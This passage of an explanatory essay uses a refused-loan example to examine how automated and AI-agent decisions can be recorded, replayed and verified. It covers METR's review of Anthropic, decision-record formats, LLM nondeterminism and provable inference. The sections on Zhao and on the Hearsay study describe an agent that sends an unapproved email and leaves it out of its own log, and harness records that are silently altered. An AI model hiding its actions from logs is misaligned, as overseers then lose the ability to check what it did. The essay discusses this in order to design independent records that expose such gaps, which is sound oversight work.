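The lender's response to the audit matters more to her than the sample. If the lender corrects only the mistakes in the 100 files, she will almost certainly still have no loan. If it searches all 5,000 for the same error, she may get one without having complained. The department's reply to the comptroller shows that an organisation may agree to improve its procedures but decline to reopen all the cases that the auditors questioned, and an auditor who can only recommend a search can't force the organisation to do one.

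### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's work in November 2026 came closer to a review of one decision, because it tested a specific written judgement. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic considered whether AI was speeding up the development of more powerful AI, and judged that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as without AI. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a large majority of the code going into the company's production systems.

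METR received a private version of Anthropic's report and much other unpublished data. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a less certain picture. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was accurate for 1.97, but a reader could have taken it to mean 1.3. Nobody could have made this criticism from the public report alone.

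In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. It judged the models as they stood at the time, although it had since seen data from later models.

Alongside this review, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which instead measured how fast Anthropic's models were improving compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. Brinsa reports that most of the team put the rate for well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier one, though 1.3 or three times wouldn't have surprised them. Benchmark scores suggested about 1.9 times in the main analysis and 1.1 to 2.9 times under other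 assumptions. METR subjectively estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase.

Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR, the company wanted to withhold confidential details that might help competitors speed up their own work. METR could share its main conclusions and disclose where redactions mattered, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Brinsa quotes METR's admission that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, also acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

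The missing evidence matters because even people at METR state the conclusion with different degrees of confidence. The review calls it plausible that the July models had crossed the early warning threshold. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra, who also works at METR, wrote that the company's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed already. Cotra was drawing on the later assessment, so the two statements may be compatible, but an outsider would need the redacted material to decide between them.

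The number of redactions would be a poor guide to how independent an audit was. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covered another part of the same Risk Report in October, under terms that let Anthropic veto publication altogether. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But they worked only from the company's internal report, so they had less confidential evidence to reveal. In November, METR saw far more confidential evidence and could publish a smaller share of it.

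METR could reconstruct Anthropic's judgement and compare it with the company's own threshold, but had no power to make Anthropic change it. No bias audit under Local Law 144 does as much for a rejected candidate. METR's published disagreement could damage Anthropic's reputation, which Bovens would count as a consequence, but the extent of the damage depends on readers who haven't seen the evidence. Mowshowitz suggests that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic and read the full report.

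## What must be recorded about a single decision

METR could test Anthropic's judgement because the company had written down the estimates behind it. Anyone who reviews the refused loan will also depend on what the lender kept. If the lender stored only the score of 470 and the refusal letter, even a reviewer with access to all its files couldn't find out which payments it had counted or whether an employee had checked them.

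A decision record covers one decision and states the inputs, the rule, who decided, the result and how to challenge it. Some of this can come from a log, a list of events that a running system generates automatically. A lender's software probably keeps a log, which might show that the software calculated a score at 10:42 on 14 October. Someone has to decide in advance what else to keep.

### Records of the whole process

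Cobbe and colleagues based their reviewability framework on English administrative law, which courts use to review decisions by public bodies. The courts mostly ask whether an official reached a decision properly, not whether it was the right one. Officials must consider all relevant information, ignore anything irrelevant, and not rely on relevant information that is factually wrong. They can take advice, but they can't leave the whole decision to someone else.

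A judge can check these things without understanding how a model works. If a public agency had refused the loan, the judge would need to know which payments it had counted, whose they were, and whether an official had considered the case or simply accepted the score. The framework borrows the courts' practice of examining the whole process, from the decision to acquire a system to the consequences of using it, but it doesn't hold private lenders to the standards for public bodies.

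This is why Cobbe and colleagues thought explanations of models were too narrow. Problems often begin outside the model, in the purpose it serves, in mistaken assumptions or in how staff use it. An explanation of the model's output doesn't show a reviewer what the staff did. It also leaves the affected person to understand the model and find its faults. And an organisation that concentrates on its model may never think to record anything else, a problem known in the framework as "unwitting opacity".

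The framework divides the process into four stages:

| Stage | Steps | What to record | Example from the loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Defining the problem, assessing impact, procurement | Aims, risk assessments, contracts with suppliers | How the credit bureau agreed to match payments to people |
| Model building | Collecting and preparing data, training, testing | Where the data came from, choices made and rejected, test results | Why a missed payment costs 40 points |
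| Decision-making | Deployment, use, consequences | Staff procedures, inputs, outputs, software version, what people did, what followed | Which payments the lender counted and who checked them |
| Investigation | Audit, disclosure | Who examined the system, what they found, what the organisation corrected or disclosed | Whether earlier complaints had revealed mix-ups |

The stray payment might have originated in commissioning, if the lender's contract let the bureau match payments by name and date of birth alone. Incomplete records can mislead a reviewer, who might blame the formula if the records covered it thoroughly but left out the matching.

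Cobbe and colleagues consider it essential to record what actually happens in each decision, because daily practice tends to depart from written procedure. For instance, the record has to show whether an employee confirmed that both missed payments belonged to the applicant.

Records should be relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to the people who will read them. Organisations should not record everything, since a reviewer may then be unable to find what matters.

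### Ten questions about one decision

The framework leaves the format of the records open. Brandes proposes one for a single decision and calls a record sufficient if it is true and if a reader who has only the record, and the items it cites, can do four things:

- explain why the decision came out as it did;
- bound the result, which means knowing what people may and may not rely on it for;
- re-derive the decision from the same material, or see exactly why that is impossible;
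- challenge it.

Brandes works out what such a record must contain by imagining it without each answer in turn. Without the address for complaints, for example, a reader could still explain the refusal and recalculate the score but couldn't challenge either. This leaves ten necessary questions, the same ones Brandes used to examine the EU's Transparency Database. The test is an argument, not an experiment, and nobody has yet measured whether readers do better with such records.

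The format is meant for decisions that the mechanical application of an agreed rule doesn't settle. If nothing needed settling, an ordinary log is enough. The refused loan qualifies if the lender follows the procedure under which a loan officer reviews every score from 450 to 499, because the officer had to decide what to do about a 470. A completed record might look like this:

| Question | Needed to | The lender's record |
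|---|---|---|
| 1. What did someone ask for or assert, and who was it? | Explain, re-derive, challenge | The applicant asked for a loan on 9 October. |
| 2. Why wasn't the answer already settled? | Explain, bound | She scored 470, and a loan officer must review scores from 450 to 499. |
| 3. What material did the decider use? | Explain, re-derive, challenge | Income of 2,400 euros a month, from payslips. Two missed payments, from the credit bureau: electricity company, March, account at her address; mobile phone company, August, account at a different address. The bureau matched both by name and date of birth. |
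| 4. Who or what decided? | Explain, challenge | Version 7 of the scoring software calculated the score. A named loan officer refused the loan. |
| 5. Which rule applied, and how? | Explain, re-derive, challenge | 310 + 0.1 × 2,400 − 40 × 2 = 470. Approval requires 500. The officer saw no reason for an exception. Employee check of the two payments: none. |
| 6. What was the result, and where and for how long does it hold? | All four uses | The lender refused this application on 14 October. She may apply again at any time. |
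| 7. What does the result not establish? | Bound | That she can't repay a loan, or that other lenders should refuse her. |
| 8. What must stay true for the result to hold? | Bound, challenge | Her income is correct, and both missed payments are hers. |
| 9. Can someone re-derive the decision, and which parts can't they repeat? | Re-derive | The score, yes, from the figures above. The officer's judgement, no. |
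| 10. On what grounds and where can someone challenge it? | Challenge | Wrong data, a wrong calculation or a skipped check. The complaints office assigns a different officer. |

The eighth answer tells a reviewer what to verify, and the third shows where to look. The phone account is at a different address, so the reviewer asks the phone company, which confirms that the customer is another person with the same name and date of birth. Without that payment, the calculation in the fifth answer gives 510. The rule in force on 14 October required 500, so the lender should have approved the loan. If the lender has since raised the threshold to 520, the record keeps the reviewer from applying the new figure. The fifth answer also shows that the lender skipped its own check, and the tenth tells the applicant where to take these findings.

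The details of the two payments matter most. If the third answer had been "two missed payments, source: credit bureau", the record would still have covered all ten questions, but the reviewer would have had no reason to contact the phone company.

### Form, adequacy, truth and correctness

Brandes separates four properties of a record that people easily confuse. A record conforms if it contains all the required fields, none of them is empty, and they don't contradict each other. Software can check this. A record is adequate if its answers are specific enough to use, which a reader has to judge. The entry "two missed payments, source: credit bureau" conforms but isn't adequate.

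A record is true, or has what Brandes calls fidelity, if it describes what happened when the lender decided. The completed loan record is true even though one payment wasn't the applicant's, because the lender counted that payment. A record that left out the phone company's payment would describe her history more accurately, but it would be a false record of the refusal, and nobody could use it to explain the 470.

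A sufficient record must be adequate and true, but the decision it describes may still be wrong, as it was here. Such a record helps the applicant because it lets a reviewer find the mistake.

The decider should also record the reasons when issuing the decision. If the loan officer writes them down only after the applicant complains, the officer can choose reasons that sound good, and a reader can't tell them from the original ones. Brandes points to a similar rule in US law, where courts judge a government agency on the grounds it invoked when it acted. Software can flag a record dated more than a day after the decision, but it can't detect a false date.

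### The 164 damaged records

Brandes wrote the format as a schema, so software can validate a record by checking it against the required fields. To see what validation would miss, Brandes wrote three sample records, about a label in a dataset, the release of an image for an advertising campaign and a change to a clinical trial's registration. A program then produced 164 copies, each with a single defect:

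| Defect | Copies | Caught by schema validation |
|---|---|---|
| A section that every record needs is missing | 51 | 51 |
| A field that answers one of the ten questions is empty | 60 | 0 |
| A field needed for this type of decision is missing | 23 | 0 |
| Two parts of the record conflict, for example because the rule cites evidence that the record doesn't list | 30 | 0 |

Validation caught every missing section and nothing else. Three further checks, which cover the other kinds of defect, caught the remaining 113 copies.

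These figures don't measure how often validation would catch mistakes in real records. Brandes built the schema, the sample records, the checks and the defects, and designed the last three kinds of defect to pass validation. With more missing sections and fewer empty fields, the share caught would have been higher than 51 out of 164. Brandes acknowledges this and therefore reports the results by type of defect.

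Some individual records are more informative than the totals, because one example can show that a problem is possible. When Brandes blanked every field the schema allowed, the record still passed validation, although all 19 fields that answer the ten questions were empty. The five example records Brandes distributed with the format passed all four checks, but they came from a template and listed the same generic route of challenge for a dispute about a label as for the admission of a piece of software. One example applied a rule about when a clinical trial had begun enrolling people but listed no evidence of that date. If the inventor of a format fills it with template text, busy loan officers probably will too. Real platforms do leave gaps, as their entries in the EU's Transparency Database showed.

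Brandes also constructed a truthful record of a misapplied rule. A system had flagged a change to a trial as important because it supposedly came after enrolment began, but the dates in the record showed it came before the study started. The record passed all four checks because none of them tested whether the rule had been applied correctly. A reader who applied the rule to the listed dates would find the mistake.

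Another constructed record falsely described the deciders as unanimous about a label on which they had disagreed. The record was clear and passed all four checks. A reader could have discovered the error only by comparing the record with another source, such as the log of the software in which people had voted.

### Records kept by someone else

The lender could falsify its record just as easily. After the applicant complains, an employee might replace "Employee check of the two payments: none" with "An employee confirmed both payments at 10:15". The new entry is specific and fits with the rest of the record. No check of this record alone can establish whether an employee confirmed the payments, because the entry would be the same either way.

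Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves a similar result for AI agents. Suppose a firm states that a person approves every email its agent sends to outsiders, and the only evidence is a log that the agent writes. In one possible case, the agent sent two approved emails and logged both. In another, it also sent an unapproved email and left it out of the log. The two logs are identical, so a reader cannot tell from the log alone whether the firm's statement is true.

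A digital signature or a hash chain, which links each log entry to the one before it, can reveal later changes to the entries but not an event that the agent never logged. In an example that Zhao constructed for teaching, the agent's signed log passes verification and lists three emails with attachments, while the firm's mail gateway, which every outgoing email must pass through, lists four.

The gateway's record shows a discrepancy but not its cause. The agent may have sent the extra email by another route, the log may have dropped it, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao would leave the question undecided until another record shows who sent the email. The firm's statement is easier to disprove than to confirm. One email the agent sent without approval disproves it, provided the list of approvals is complete, while confirming it requires records that would have revealed any such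 email.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 16 frameworks for building AI agents and found that in every one, the program that runs the agent is also the only one that writes the record. When they made one such program omit or invent text in 28 runs, the hash chain over its record still passed verification every time.

Careful reading often failed to detect altered records. Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 records of coding tasks and gave the altered and original versions to three language models and a panel of people. The model that best distinguished the two flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals as altered. The panel, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals. Another model flagged 85% of the altered records but also 42% of the originals.

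The researchers then kept a second record, outside the program, of what passed between it and the language model. Comparing the two records exposed 64 of 66 alterations in a later set of runs and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The comparison also revealed gaps that nobody had introduced deliberately. In 19 of 28 runs, the widely used program SWE-agent had left out actions that the model requested, though its records looked complete.

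For the refused loan, the credit bureau might have such a second record. If its access log shows that no employee opened the details of the phone account on 14 October, the lender's entry about a check at 10:15 is probably false. The phone company's customer file would expose the stray payment, but the bureau's file would not, because the lender copied the mistake from it. A second record helps only if whoever keeps it knew the disputed fact independently.

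Whoever keeps the record also has to be independent of whoever makes the decision. Zhao assumes that the agent's operators can't alter the second record, and gives the example of a gateway run by another team at the same firm. A manager in charge of both teams might be able to change both records, so an applicant has more reason to trust a record kept by another company.

### Cost, privacy and changed behaviour

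Keeping all these records takes storage and staff time, and can slow down the systems that produce them. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) cites mobile apps that generated gigabytes of audit data within minutes. This is a strong objection to recording everything, but a weaker one to the loan record, which fits on a page and mostly uses data the lender already has. Brandes would keep such records only when people who took no part in a decision will rely on it and reading too much into the result would matter.

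Privacy is harder to reconcile with review. The applicant's record contains her income and debts, and also information about a stranger, the phone company's customer. Deleting the address on the phone account would protect that customer but remove the clue that led the reviewer to the error. Chappidi and colleagues mention a real case in which a police force deleted the images of people its face recognition system hadn't recognised. This protected those people's privacy but made it harder to assess whether the system was fair.

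Restricting access may work better than deleting the data. The lender could tell the applicant only that the phone account has a different address and let the reviewer see the actual address. Zhao similarly recommends that a second record contain only the fields needed to settle the question, with limits on who can see it and how long it is kept.

Records also change the behaviour of the people who keep them. Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 professionals in 21 countries who built, managed or used algorithmic systems. Of these, 58 agreed that record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of the 58 described the changes as positive, mentioning benefits such as better compliance and efficiency. Some of the 22 who had seen employees change their behaviour thought colleagues had become more careful.

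Record-keeping also had less welcome effects. Twenty-three respondents said employees had tried to resist or evade it, and 47 said their organisation used the records to monitor or improve staff performance. One described an "Orwellian feeling". A loan officer who knows that managers count exceptions might stop making them, and applicants with unusual circumstances would lose the benefit of the officer's judgement.

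One respondent reported that people had made "mass changes to information" to meet their performance targets and reversed them after the audit. An auditor who checked the records before the reversal would have seen a consistent set of false records. Chappidi and colleagues also say that employees may adjust the timing of entries, interpret events favourably or falsify records outright. Brandes cites the survey as showing that some respondents described colleagues doing these things, which goes slightly further than the survey does. Sixteen respondents said their organisations had found problems in their records, such as missing details and inconsistencies, but these may not have been deliberate.

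The respondents came from an online recruitment platform and most had no more than five years' experience, so the percentages may not hold for organisations in general. They described records about all sorts of algorithmic systems, kept mostly for internal purposes. Seventy-four said their organisation kept records to monitor or improve a system's performance, and 31 mentioned legal compliance. Records designed for engineers may be of little use to someone who wants to challenge a single decision.

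The survey is a good reason not to trust a record just because it exists, but it is not a reason to keep fewer records. If no record were kept, the employee who skipped the check would not need to falsify one, and the reviewer could not find the discrepancy by comparing it with the bureau's log.

### What AI agents should log

Suppose the lender replaces its staff with AI agents. One retrieves the applicant's payment history, another checks it and a third decides. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, warns that in such a chain it becomes difficult to work out which agent caused an error, especially if each keeps a separate log. The guidance recommends that organisations

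- log agents' actions and decisions by default;
- keep a unified log of all exchanges between agents;
- record which tools agents use, and the results, in a form people can read;
- log changes to agents' identities and permissions;
- require agents to show where key parts of their answers came from;
- prevent agents from writing to the logs.

With a unified log, a reviewer could see whether the checking agent had received the address on the phone account. The agencies admit that such logs can be very large, repetitive and loosely structured, so someone would still have to extract a record of the one refusal. They also advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which presumably excludes deciding on loans.

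Cranefield and Oren write that, to answer for a task, an agent should record the relevant facts at each decision, the options it considered, the one it chose and why, and what happened next. It is hard to settle how much of this is enough, partly because the agent and its reviewer may disagree about what was relevant. Facts can also change while an agent works. If the bureau corrected the applicant's file an hour before the refusal, a reviewer would want to know whether the agent should have checked the file again.

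The "why" needs particular care if the agent runs on a language model, because its written reasons may leave out what influenced it. A record can keep those reasons as the agent's own account, but something other than the agent should record what it did. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) gives that job to the system that monitors the agent. It also calls for every agent to have a named owner, a one-line purpose written by that owner, only the permissions that purpose needs, and an expiry date. Recording the owner's name would tell the applicant who at the lender was responsible for the agent that refused her.

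Ordinary logs often omit the options that a system rejected. *Brain API* (Chernov, 2026) proposes a record that lists every option, the rules applied to each, the final choice and the reasons for rejecting the others. Chernov compared a prototype with a conventional system that approves or blocks one proposed action at a time. The prototype's record contained answers to all six questions that Chernov thought an auditor would ask, while the conventional log contained answers to two. The conventional log showed whether the system had allowed an action and why it had blocked one, but not whether an acceptable alternative existed.

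An auditor could also re-derive all ten tested decisions from the prototype's records alone, by taking the highest-ranked option that had passed the rules. This confirms that each choice followed from the recorded options and rankings, but not that the record was true. The prototype also did not record the circumstances at the time, such as cost limits or the sensitivity of the data, although Chernov's definition of a complete record includes them.

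## Re-running and verifying a decision

A reviewer with a good record of the refused loan can check the decision by replay, which means running the same version of the system on the same inputs to see whether it gives the same output. The record states the version of the lender's formula and the inputs, which always give 470, and a pocket calculator is enough to check this. Chernov's prototype also applied fixed rules, so an auditor could re-derive its decisions from the records alone.

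If the re-run produces the same score, that confirms only that the score follows from the recorded data, which still include the stray payment. But once the reviewer suspects the phone account, they can run the decision again without that payment to see whether the error changed the outcome.

### Replaying a language model's recommendation

If a language model recommended the refusal, the reviewer needs a good deal more:

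- everything the model received, including the lender's standing instructions;
- any documents the software retrieved, as they stood that day;
- the exact version of the model, and ideally the hardware and software that ran it;
- the settings, such as the temperature, which controls how much chance enters into the answer;
- the random numbers the software drew.

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, or token, and the software then uses random numbers to draw one. Suppose the model gives "refuse" a probability of 60% and "approve" 40%. If the lender kept everything except the random numbers, a second run could approve an applicant whom the first run refused. A reviewer who ran the applicant's file 100 times and got about 60 refusals would learn that the lender had left the loan partly to chance, which is more important than whether the first answer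 was repeatable.

Many companies use hosted models, which run on the provider's computers, so they can't record everything on this list. *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026) documented its calls to several hosted models and had to enter the providers' default settings as unknown. Even a setting the customer chooses may have no effect. According to DeepSeek's documentation, quoted in *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), setting a temperature for its reasoning model causes no error but changes nothing. A lender could therefore accurately log that it set the temperature to 0, even though the setting did not affect the model's output.

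### Server load and rounding

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the most probable token. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. The most common one appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

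The differences start with rounding. Computers store most of a model's numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add them can change the sum. With three digits,

(1,000 + 4) + 4 = 1,000, because 1,004 rounds to 1,000 each time

1,000 + (4 + 4) = 1,010, because 1,008 rounds to 1,010

This alone wouldn't make the answers vary. When Thinking Machines repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times on the same data, it got exactly the same result every time. But a provider processes requests from many customers in batches, and its software adds numbers in an order that depends on the batch size, which in turn depends on how busy the servers are. The applicant's recommendation could therefore depend on how many other people were using the same model at the time.

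The difference is usually too small to matter, but it can change the output when two tokens are almost tied. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) reports one such case, caused by a software component rather than the batch. At the 280th token, one candidate's score fell from 24.625 to 24.5, another candidate overtook it, and the text differed from then on. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found the problem especially pronounced in reasoning models, where a small early difference can grow into a different chain of thought.

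Qi and colleagues also changed only the other customers' requests in a batch, and found that ordinary batching produced the same text in just 52.59% of the pairs they compared. Actions were more stable, with a change in the batch altering the call in two of 188 requests that asked a model to call a software function. Similarly, in *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 at temperature 0 produced 6 to 11 versions of a program per experiment, all correct but differing in things like variable names and comments.

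Replaying the refusal would therefore often produce different reasons but the same recommendation. The reviewer shouldn't treat different wording as a sign that the lender falsified its record. A different recommendation is more serious, and is most likely for applicants close to the approval threshold.

### Making outputs repeatable

Thinking Machines rewrote the routines that add numbers so that they use the same order for every batch size, and all 1,000 answers then came out identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, producing 1,000 short texts took 26 seconds with the normal routines, 55 with the new ones and 42 with an improved version. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes building the new routines into SGLang, a program for running language models. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the slowdown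 in SGLang at about 34%.

*LLM-42* (2026) reports a test in which a single request for repeatable output cut the throughput of the whole batch by 56%. That slowdown may be why companies mostly use repeatable output for debugging. *LLM-42* instead proposes generating text the fast way, then checking it and redoing it where necessary, only for the requests that need repeatable output.

Of the recent remedies, the one from Qi and colleagues adds the least processing time. It keeps the ordinary routines but always gives a protected request the same place in a batch of fixed size and shape. The protected request's output then stayed the same whatever the other requests contained, and one version of the method added 0.5% to 0.8% to the processing time. The method works within one fixed set-up, so the reviewer would need the same hardware, software and batch size. That is reasonable to ask for a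 month after the refusal, but harder to provide five years later, when the lender may have replaced its machines.

Running a model on a different type of chip can also change the numbers it calculates. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) found that three types of Nvidia chip still produced different numbers with the leading earlier remedy, though the output tokens were usually the same. The paper's replacement routines gave identical results on three generations of chips, but only for some of a model's calculations.

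A lender could also leave the system unchanged and keep better records. According to *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), a checker can reproduce an output exactly, with no slowdown in normal use, if someone has recorded details such as the chip model and batch size. This doesn't apply to software that adds numbers in whatever order its parallel processes finish. For a hosted model, only the provider knows the batch size, and *GYROval* (2026) reports that hosted services currently don't guarantee repeatable output. The lender's contract would have to require the provider to supply these details.

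### When a provider changes or withdraws a model

None of these remedies helps if the model is no longer available. Suppose the applicant complains after 18 months, and the provider has withdrawn the model that recommended refusing her. The lender can run her file through the newer model, but a recommendation to approve wouldn't show what the old model did or why. Using the newer model to explain the refusal would be the same mistake as using a later version of the formula.

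The model may also change while its name stays the same. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) lists silent updates among the reasons why commercial models give different outputs for identical inputs. *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* requested "mistral-large-latest" from one provider, and the responses gave the same name. Presumably that name refers to the newest version, so a lender that logged that name couldn't later tell which version it had used.

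*Belief-State Engine* used a fixed model version where the provider allowed it, and repeated its tests on a model with downloadable weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A lender that uses such a model can keep its own copy and the software to run it. With a closed model, the lender depends on the provider, which could agree to keep withdrawn versions and run them for a court or regulator.

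The lender can decide the applicant's case again even if it no longer has the model. The reviewer found the stray payment by contacting the phone company, and a new decision does not require the old model's output. Losing the model matters more when the dispute is about the model itself, such as whether an employee's note changed its recommendation. A reviewer can test that by deleting the note and running the file again, but only on the model that produced the recommendation.

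### Finding the step that mattered

AI agents that work in several steps make such tests harder. A reviewer who wants to know which step led to a refusal can change one step, let the software run the later ones again, and see how far the result moves. Shah's *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) uses this approach. Mahale constructed a four-step example to show how it can go wrong. At the lender, the steps might be these:

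1. An agent picks a letter template, 0 or 1, by the toss of a coin. This has no effect on the outcome.
2. An agent retrieves the payment history, which comes out as 0 or 1 with equal chances.
3. An agent picks a greeting, 0 or 1, also by coin toss and also with no effect.
4. An agent enters the result. Nine times out of ten it copies the value from the payment history, and otherwise it enters the opposite.

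outcome = 0.5 × payment history + 0.5 × entry

In the original run, the payment history and the entry were both 1, so the outcome was 1. The effect of a step is the average outcome after drawing that step again, minus the original outcome.

Redrawing the payment history gives 0 half the time and 1 half the time, so the average outcome falls to 0.5 and the effect is −0.50. Redrawing the template should change nothing, but the software also redraws the payment history because it comes after the template, and the average outcome again falls to 0.5. The template therefore gets the same −0.50 as the payment history, which decided the case. This happens in every run of the example, so repeating the test doesn't help.

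The confusion disappears if the later steps reuse their original random numbers. A new template then leaves the payment history and the entry at 1, and the effect is zero:

| Step | Role | Effect with new random numbers | Effect with the original ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template | Irrelevant | −0.50 | 0 |
| Payment history | Decisive | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Greeting | Irrelevant | −0.05 | 0 |
| Entry | Carries out the result | −0.05 | −0.05 |

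Even so, an effect of zero doesn't prove that a step was irrelevant. In about one run in ten, the original random number makes the agent enter the opposite of the payment history. If the test reuses that number, a payment history of 1 always leads to an entry of 0, and a history of 0 to an entry of 1. The outcome is 0.5 either way, so the test measures an effect of exactly zero for the decisive step. If the reviewer instead holds the entry fixed and changes only the payment history, the outcome changes by 0.25 on average. Mahale simulated 20,000 runs, and this cancellation was possible in 9.74% of them.

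The lender's log therefore has to store the random numbers or a way to regenerate them. Mahale recommends calculating each number only from the run, the step and the repetition number, so that changing an early step doesn't alter the numbers that later steps receive. An engineer can build this in at the start without extra work but can't add it afterwards. With the original numbers, a reviewer can tell whether a step had no effect or had an effect that was cancelled out.

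The log should also contain each step's input and output, the model and hardware, and any outside data as it was when the agent read it. It has to mark actions that a replay should not repeat, such as sending the applicant a refusal letter. The set of probabilities from which the model drew each token takes the most resources to record. Without it, a reviewer can still estimate a step's effect, but less precisely.

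All this comes from a constructed example. Mahale chose the worst case, in which the payment history and the entry have equal weight, and the false zero never occurred in tests with five other weightings. The planned test on a real system didn't take place because none was available. The example therefore shows that a log without random numbers can mislead a reviewer, but not how often this would happen at a real lender. Hosted models also have the earlier problem, because they don't repeat exactly even with the same random numbers. Shah's method reports how often a replay reproduces the original actions, and Mahale would ignore any effect smaller than the variation between unchanged runs.

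Two careful reviewers could still name different steps if they used different rules. Shah's rule picks the last step whose effect clearly differs from zero, which was the entry in all 60 runs that Mahale compared. Picking the step with the largest effect, using the original random numbers, gave the payment history in 52 of those runs. Shah's rule finds where the outcome became inevitable, while the largest effect shows where the difference came from, which is what an applicant would want to know if her file contained someone else's payment.

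### Committing to a rule in advance

A replay requires access to the system, and a lender may regard its formula as a trade secret. In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Joshua Kroll and colleagues proposed that a decider commit to a rule in advance and later prove that it applied the rule, without revealing it. For the lender, this would work as follows:

1. Before taking applications, the lender turns its formula into a code and publishes the code. Nobody can work out the formula from it, and the lender can't later find a different formula that fits it. Cryptographers call this a commitment.
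2. When the lender refuses someone, it supplies a proof that the committed formula, applied to her data, gives a score below 500.
3. She, or a regulator, uses software to check the proof against the published code.

A proof is zero-knowledge if it reveals nothing except that the statement is true. One common type of commitment shows how anyone can check a calculation on hidden numbers. To commit to a number *m*, the lender picks a secret random number *r* and publishes

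gᵐ × hʳ

Here *g* and *h* are public numbers, and the computer keeps only the remainder after dividing by a very large prime, which makes it practically impossible to work backwards to *m*. Multiplying two commitments adds the numbers inside them:

(gᵐ × hʳ) × (gⁿ × hˢ) = gᵐ⁺ⁿ × hʳ⁺ˢ

The lender commits separately to the three numbers in its formula, which are 3,100, 1 and −400 when written in tenths of a point to avoid fractions. The applicant raises the commitment for income to the power of 2,400 and the one for missed payments to the power of 2, then multiplies the two results by the remaining commitment. She now has a commitment to 3,100 + 2,400 − 800 = 4,700 tenths, or 470 points, although she has seen none of the numbers in the formula. The lender reveals the score and the matching combination of its random numbers, and she checks that they match the combined commitment.

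This reveals too much if applicants cooperate, because three of them with sufficiently different data could combine their scores and solve for the three secret numbers. The lender would do better to prove only that the score is below 500. In a typical proof of this kind, the lender first commits to scrambled versions of its calculation and then answers randomly chosen questions about them. The scrambling keeps the answers from revealing the formula. A lender making a false claim can prepare for only some of the questions, so it will almost certainly fail if it is asked enough of them.

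The scheme would have suited the dispute over Dun & Bradstreet's credit score, where the court's expert wanted the formula disclosed so the customer could recalculate her result. It would also stop a lender from secretly using a harsher formula for some applicants, or from claiming after a complaint that the threshold had been 520 all along. But the lender must publish a single commitment at a known time, because if it registered ten formulas, it could pick whichever produced the result it wanted.

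### Proofs for large models

The same idea can show which language model produced an answer, but the proof has to cover billions of weights instead of three numbers. In September 2026, *Beyond Training* found that none of the four vendors it examined offered such proofs, and said they cost orders of magnitude too much to be commercially viable. By November, that assessment was too pessimistic for some uses.

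Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times normal inference. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) describes a competing system and compares the two. FlashProve handles a model with 400 billion weights and keeps them secret, but by default each proof checks only one token. That might be enough if the model answers "refuse" straight away, but if it reasons first, the lender could have tampered with the reasoning that led to that answer.

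Sable's proofs cover the whole reply, including any random draws. They don't hide the model, and roughly 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights, so Solberg intends the system for models whose weights are public. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) saves work by proving only a sample of the calculation.

| System | Largest model reported | What a proof covers | Proving cost | Hides the weights |
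|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | 400 billion parameters | One token by default | 70 to 95 times normal | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion parameters | The whole reply | 41 to 50 times normal; 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens | No |
| Seal, Then Sample | 70 billion parameters | 5 of 163 parts | 21 minutes | No |

A fortyfold increase in cost is prohibitive for a chatbot with millions of users, but a lender that refuses 5,000 people a year could prove every refusal with Sable for about $320, if each file fitted into 4,096 tokens. Bank statements may well be longer, but proving a file of 16,384 tokens would cost only about 28 cents at the same price.

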